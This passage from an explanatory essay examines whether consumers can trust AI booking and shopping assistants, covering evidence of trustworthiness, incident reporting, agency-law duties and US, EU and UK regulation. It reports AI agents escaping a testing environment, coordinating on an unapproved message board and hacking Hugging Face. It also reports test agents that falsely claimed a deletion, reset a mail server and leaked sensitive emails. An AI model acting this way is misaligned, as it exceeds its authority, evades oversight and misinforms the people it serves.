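The audit has a milder form of the same weakness. The researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini without logging in, through connections in the Netherlands, so the results may not hold for someone whose assistant remembers her past purchases. The traveller's own tests are better in this respect if they look like her ordinary requests. A real trip she has already researched is a better test than an invented one.

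A person can't verify some of an assistant's work on her own. If it drafts her will, no one may notice its mistakes until after her death. If it advises against a medical scan and she stays well, she can't tell whether the advice was good or she was lucky. Asking again or changing a detail might expose carelessness, but an assistant can be consistent and impartial and still be wrong about the law. For such work she has to rely on someone who can judge it, such as a lawyer or a doctor, or on people who have tested the assistant on cases with known answers.

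## Relying on developers, auditors and the law

A traveller would need to check about 150 bookings and find no errors to show that an assistant gets no more than 2% of them wrong. A testing organisation could check that many in a week and pay someone to repeat every search in full. She can rely on other people's evidence instead of her own, but only if it concerns the product she uses and comes from someone who was free to publish a bad result.

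### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues sort the evidence that could justify trust into three levels. The first is the assistant's design, which covers what the developer did to make it safe and aligned and how it performed in tests, including tests of how people behave when they use it. The second is the developer's practices, such as published commitments, a testing team separate from the people who build the product, and a process for reporting problems after release. The third is governance by outsiders, such as regulators, auditors and civil society groups, who can check developers' claims and help users get redress.

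Manzini and colleagues argue that no level of safeguards is enough alone. Developers can't foresee everything a model will do or every way people will use it. Good practices inside the company help, but the company also has to make money and may have legitimate reasons for keeping some details secret. Outsiders don't face that commercial pressure, but they may struggle to work out which of several companies was responsible for a failure. Manzini and colleagues regard even good documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

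In late 2026, most of the evidence a user can find is at the first level. Developers publish long reports on new models, such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. But a travel site that builds on such a model adds its own system prompt, fare database and commissions, which the model's report doesn't cover. The user needs evidence about both companies but often has it for only one. Even when a single company runs everything, the most useful facts may be missing. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its advertising business affects the recommendations.

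A company's promises are better evidence when they are precise. One leaked contract could disprove "no airline pays us for placement", while "we put travellers first" is too vague to disprove. In the United States, a false promise to customers is also a deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against. A precise promise is therefore better evidence from a large company with a lot to lose than from a site set up last month.

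Users could gain most from outside testing. Academic researchers have measured steering and consistency, but often through developer interfaces or without logging in. A consumer group could instead pool its members' ordinary bookings. If 300 members each checked one randomly chosen booking and found nothing wrong, that would be good evidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 1%. Few travellers could gather that much evidence alone. The company would also find it hard to treat these customers differently from others. But the result would be an average, so it would be less informative about a trip with three connections, and the group would have to repeat the test after each update.

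### When a company reports its own failures

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a failure that became public in stages. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had hacked part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

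OpenAI's report came after the victim had gone public, so it is weak evidence that the company would have come forward unprompted. Anthropic's October report is somewhat better evidence of candour because the company itself told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, though more than eleven weeks late.

When a company volunteers that its assistant failed, people have reason to trust the assistant less and the company's other statements a little more. The admission doesn't make the assistant more reliable, so someone who reads that a model works around restrictions should give it fewer permissions, however much she admires the company for saying so.

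Comparing assistants by the number of incidents their developers report can mislead a customer. Suppose two companies' assistants each cause 100 incidents a year. One company searches its logs thoroughly and publishes 80, while the other hardly looks and publishes 5. The second assistant seems 16 times safer, though both cause the same number of incidents. If enough customers compare assistants this way, the first company will have a motive to stop looking.

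Companies' totals can be compared only if every company has to look for problems and report them in the same way. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make companies tell the FTC about unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from users' instructions, with deadlines that depend on severity. A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would create a reporting system modelled on aviation's, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). But that system would be voluntary, so the companies that look hardest for problems could still appear the worst.

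The July and October reports both concerned behaviour the companies say they didn't intend. A company that is paid to steer its customers has much less reason to disclose it, and the customers are unlikely to notice.

### How people trust agents they can't supervise

People have long handed their affairs to brokers and lawyers whose work they couldn't check, and the law helps make this reasonable. In American law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal certain duties. Cheong and colleagues focus on four of these duties and argue that AI agents can't fulfil any of them.

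| Duty | What a human travel agent owes her client | Why an AI agent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | To choose flights for the client's benefit and take no secret commission | Its provider's interests enter through training and system prompts |
| Disclosure | To tell the client what she would want to know, such as a tight connection | It can't reliably report what it knows, what it did or what a task will cost |
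| Care | To work as competently as travel agents normally do | No profession has set a standard for it, and its results vary from run to run |
| Obedience | To stay within her authority and follow lawful instructions | It misses some instructions and can't verify who gave them |

These duties reduce the need for supervision. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the duty of loyalty is meant to work so that the principal doesn't have to spell out everything the agent may and may not do. In their example, a boss tells an assistant that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though other services cost $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person with the same instructions could believe the boss would agree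 to it.

An agent who breaches a duty has to compensate the principal for any harm and may have to hand over the profit. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. A travel agent who secretly takes $50 from an airline can owe that money to her client even if the flight was the best available, so the client doesn't have to prove that a better one existed.

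The drawback of this protection is that any choice the agent makes within her authority binds the client, even if it is a mistake or a decision the client would never have made.

### Why software can't carry these duties

Some of the failures that Cheong and colleagues describe come from a lack of competence. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a stored file and they were still in the conversation. Another agent reset a mail server to delete one email, and agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information because a stranger said the request was urgent. Better models may make such failures rare.

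The point about deterrence is harder to address by improving the model. A human agent behaves well partly because she could lose her income, reputation or freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to behave differently.

Loyalty is also difficult because several companies shape what the agent does. Cheong and colleagues add that undivided loyalty could be dangerous, since an assistant devoted only to its user might ignore safety rules. This seems to ask more of loyalty than the law does. A lawyer isn't disloyal for refusing to help a client commit fraud, and neither is an assistant. An assistant would be disloyal, though, if it favoured an airline because the airline paid for it.

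Cheong and colleagues also find difficulties with holding the companies liable instead. The same harmful output could come from careless testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off, and an outsider without the logs can't tell which. Employers are normally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. This rule is hard to apply to software because courts decide what falls within that scope partly by whether the employee had a personal motive, which software doesn't have.

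These are good reasons not to hold the software responsible for a breach, but weaker reasons to excuse the companies. Cheong and colleagues themselves say that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. They suggest making companies pay for certain harms without proof of fault, and requiring a company that controls the evidence to prove that it wasn't responsible.

### Putting the duty on the companies

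In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument. Desai and Riedl expect companies to try such defences more often if courts begin to treat software as a legal agent. They want companies to remain responsible for their products.

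Desai and Riedl would address disloyalty by adding loyalty and disclosure to the aims of training, rather than by creating a new legal duty. Developers already train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but Desai and Riedl argue that these aims don't deal with conflicts of interest. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 when another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent was helpful, but it was disloyal if it chose the more expensive shop because that shop pays the agent's provider.

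This could protect the users of every application built on a model, much as Claude 4.5 Opus mostly refused to promote payday lenders whatever the system prompt suggested. But nobody could enforce it directly. Developers would have to train their models to resist instructions from the companies that pay to build on them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose the duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent. They expect Congress or a regulator would have to create it, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, which users of AI agents don't do. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and avoid steering users towards partners in ways that materially harm those users. They would need informed consent to use people's data for anything beyond the task,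 and specific consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

The proposal is deliberately narrow, applying the duty only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and at first mainly in finance and healthcare. A traveller who asks an assistant which flight to take and then books it herself has delegated no authority, so under this proposal the provider would owe her no loyalty even if the assistant hid the $240 flight. Yet most people seem to use assistants this way.

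Legal scholars have already debated many of the same questions about companies that hold vast amounts of personal data. In 2015 Jack Balkin argued that these companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such a duty would conflict with the duty that directors owe to shareholders. Critics also object that online platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely act for any one of them.

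Cheong and colleagues think that agency law suits AI agents better than it suited platforms, because the user delegates a particular task to the agent. This largely answers the objection that nobody has delegated anything. A company's duties to users would still conflict with its duties to shareholders, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that healthcare and finance companies already owe duties to patients and clients, which sometimes override those to shareholders.

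The objection about conflicting users may be the hardest to answer. In Anthropic's market experiment, Claude bargained for both buyers and sellers. A human agent may serve two principals with opposing interests only if both give informed consent. If one company's assistants come to handle both sides of most sales, nearly everyone would have to give that consent, so it wouldn't mean much.

### What disclosure and loyalty would leave out

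Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that a simpler rule, letting companies take commissions if they disclose them, works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate the disclosure and another service to switch to. If every travel assistant takes commissions, a traveller who dislikes them has no alternative. Delegation adds another problem, because the assistant may click through the booking site's terms for her, and then no human reads the notice about commissions. Disclosure still has some value, since journalists and regulators can use it to decide where to look.

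A duty of loyalty would avoid some of these problems but could create others. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that strict duties could push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees, which some users can't afford. Companies that fear lawsuits might also add consent requests, which people tend to approve without reading.

The duty would also not cover harms that involve no conflict of interest. An assistant can favor a famous airline because of its training data, or misread a timetable, without serving anyone else's interests. Users would need a duty of care to protect them against such harms.

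Enforcement is the biggest difficulty. Few users would notice that an assistant had cost them $70 by hiding a cheaper flight, and fewer would sue over it, but over a million such bookings, users would lose $70 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough.

### American law in December 2026

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI agents. The closest thing to one is Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a draft for comment on June 29, 2026 and introduced on July 21 as S. 5051 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). It then went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

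The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), covers agents that people authorise to deal with large online platforms, defined as those with over 50 million American customers in a month. Such an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act as carefully as a prudent person, keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request. Companies could not remove these duties through their terms of service. The FTC would register providers and enforce the rules. Each affected user would count as a separate violation when fines are calculated, which would make it worth pursuing a company that takes a little from each of many people.

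The draft has gaps that matter to users. A log of the assistant's actions might not list the flights it passed over. The draft also counts someone who runs an agent for herself as its provider, so the owner of the inbox that OpenClaw emptied might have owed these duties to herself. Certification by an independent body would create a presumption that an agent complies. The draft would bar any single provider or platform from supplying most of that body's revenue, but several providers together could supply all of it. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that even the bill Warner introduced doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority, or when a request for "a good hotel in New York" leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected.

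Other proposals are at an early stage. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill at a September 30 hearing to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. That bill would help the victims of an incident like the one at Hugging Face more than a traveller who overpaid.

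For now, American users depend mostly on the FTC's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases have mainly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". The FTC's guidelines also require people who endorse products to disclose connections that could affect how much weight their endorsement deserves. The guidelines should in principle cover AI assistants, but it isn't clear how the FTC would enforce them when an agent buys something on its own.

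In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. An inquiry isn't a finding that either company broke the law, and these subjects aren't closely related to whether an assistant steers what people buy.

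### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems for listed high-risk uses, which include hiring but not booking flights. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings, but it covers only companies that the European Commission has designated.

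Ordinary consumer law may protect a traveller more. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers, including by leaving out important facts. Since 2022 it has specifically banned search results that don't clearly disclose paid placement. An assistant that ranks flights on request does much the same job as a search engine, so there is a good case that the ban applies to it.

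The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies release after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless, and courts can presume some facts when evidence is too hard for the victim to get. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so it might help someone whose assistant deleted her family photographs. It doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as paying too much for a ticket.

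In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also forbids misleading statements and omissions. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide without going to court that a company broke these rules, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

These European and British consumer rules bind the company whether or not its software counts as an agent, which avoids much of the difficulty that Cheong and colleagues describe. But they mostly forbid misleading people and don't require anyone to find the best flight. A site that clearly says it lists its partner airlines first may still be allowed to offer the $310 flight ahead of the $240 one. A traveller who wants loyalty would do better to look for a company that promises it in its contract, because she or a regulator could then enforce the promise.
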